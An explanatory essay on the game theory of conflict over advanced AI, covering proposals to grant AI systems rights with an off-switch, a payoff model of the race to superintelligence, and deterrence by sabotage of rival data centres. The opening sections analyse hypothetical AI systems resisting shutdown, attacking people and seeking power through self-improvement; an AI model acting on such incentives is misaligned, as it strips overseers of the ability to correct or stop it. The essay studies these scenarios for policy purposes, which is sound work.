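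In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that such shifts in power are especially likely with AI. More data and computing power make the systems steadily more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to improve themselves. Some bargains would also shift power, since an AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger by gaining the right to improve itself. Even a partial compromise would therefore change what each side could demand next. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities.

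In their joint article, Salib and Goldstein propose making an AI's rights conditional on similar limits. An AI could not invest in weapons, and it could improve itself only under human oversight. The penalty for breaking these rules would depend on how much power the AI stood to gain, since the breach might not yet have harmed anyone. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would lower the AI's F. These measures have to work before the AI becomes strong enough to ignore them. Salib and Goldstein admit that if they fail, granting rights may only have postponed the conflict until people had no chance of winning.

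Some experts also worry that giving an AI rights would make it illegal to switch off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance one right against another, and that existing law would allow people to shut down a dangerous AI with rights if they followed a fair procedure. The procedure also affects the AI's incentives, because if its owners could switch it off whenever they liked, it would have the same reason to attack as an AI without rights.

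*Against Coercion* (2026) extends the case for property rights to AI far more capable than people. One of its arguments is that AI systems would benefit from a legal order that protected them from each other. This could give an AI a reason to obey the law even if it gained nothing from trading with people. But such an order would not necessarily protect people.

### Which game is the AI race?

The second conflict is between states racing to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common view that each state should build it whatever its rival does. It quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A country that held back therefore could not retaliate if its rival built one. Ash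 concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

The essay's model has two equally matched sides. Let V be the gain from winning the race, which is also what the loser loses. Let r be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and D the harm this does to each side. If neither builds, each gets 0. The payoffs are then

P = 0

F = (1 − r)V − rD

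W = −rD

S = −(1 − r)V − rD.

W − S is (1 − r)V, so each side has a reason to build if its rival is building. F is greater than P only when r is less than V / (V + D). In the table, V is 10 and D is 90, so the game changes when r reaches 10 per cent.

| Chance of losing control | F | W | S | Game | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 12% | −2 | −10.8 | −19.6 | Stag hunt | 19% |
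| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt | 56% |

Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends on whether the rivals believe the winner could control what it had built. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk of disaster above 10 per cent is enough to make the race a stag hunt. The risk would have to exceed 50 per cent, as Ash says, only if disaster were no worse than victory is good.

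Ash's fear of losing the race cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the loser's payoff does not affect F or P. But it makes peace harder to keep. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, the belief threshold in the last row would fall from 56 to 45 per cent.

The essay notes that the AI executives Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while others have said only that it is not zero. Leaders may also disagree about the value of winning. One reader commented that a leader might hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. If even one side thinks the risk is low enough to justify building alone, the other will expect it to build, and so both will.

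The model also assumes that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. Suppose a side working alone could take more care, so that its risk was 5 per cent, while a race would raise the risk to 20 per cent. F would then be 5, S would be −14 and W would be −18. These payoffs make the game chicken, in which a side that is sure its rival will build does better by staying out.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

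In a stag hunt, two states mainly need a way to check that neither is building in secret. If one state thinks the risk of losing control is small, checking is not enough, and something also has to make building less attractive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage can do this, and calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

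Hendrycks and his co-authors think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They argue that no major power would let a rival come close to AI dominance, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore disable the project. They might begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage the AI's training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

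They call this sabotage "preventive", but also refer to "preemptive" attacks. "Preventive" is the better word, because the saboteur would fear a rival's future power rather than an imminent attack. Their precedents are also preventive, including American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. "Preventive" would still fit if the saboteur might soon lose the chance to stop the project, as with the Osirak reactor.

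Nuclear retaliation punishes an attacker after it strikes, whereas most of the sabotage in this plan would only make a project fail. A state that tried and failed might lose little more than what it had invested. Suppose restraint is worth 10, a successful project 12 and a sabotaged one 9. Trying is worthwhile if the project has more than a one in three chance of escaping sabotage. If success brings dominance worth 20 instead of 12, any chance above one in eleven is enough, so sabotage would have to work at least 91 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. A harsher response that left the state with 0 would have to work only half the time.

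Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be reliable because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

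*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether projects would stay this vulnerable. Deterrence would slow both sides down, but better surveillance using AI could make secret sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. A rival may not believe a threat to start a war over a data centre. If a state carried out the threat, the rival might not know whether the missiles were aimed only at data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centres far from cities, partly to limit the harm from such a strike.

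According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement can be stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Secrecy makes this difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that leave few traces, and note that training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps to hide many attacks. But a state that blames a software fault will probably fix it and try again, so hidden sabotage can delay a project without deterring anyone. A state that knows its rivals could sabotage its project may also blame them for a genuine fault.

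Each side also has to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a rival's code and report only whether the rival was keeping to agreed limits. Without reliable inspections, a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Finally, each side must still be able to sabotage the other's project after an attack on its own. If one side's first cyberattack could ruin the other side's project and stop that side from responding, the attacker could go on to build superintelligence alone. Each side would therefore have a reason to attack first.
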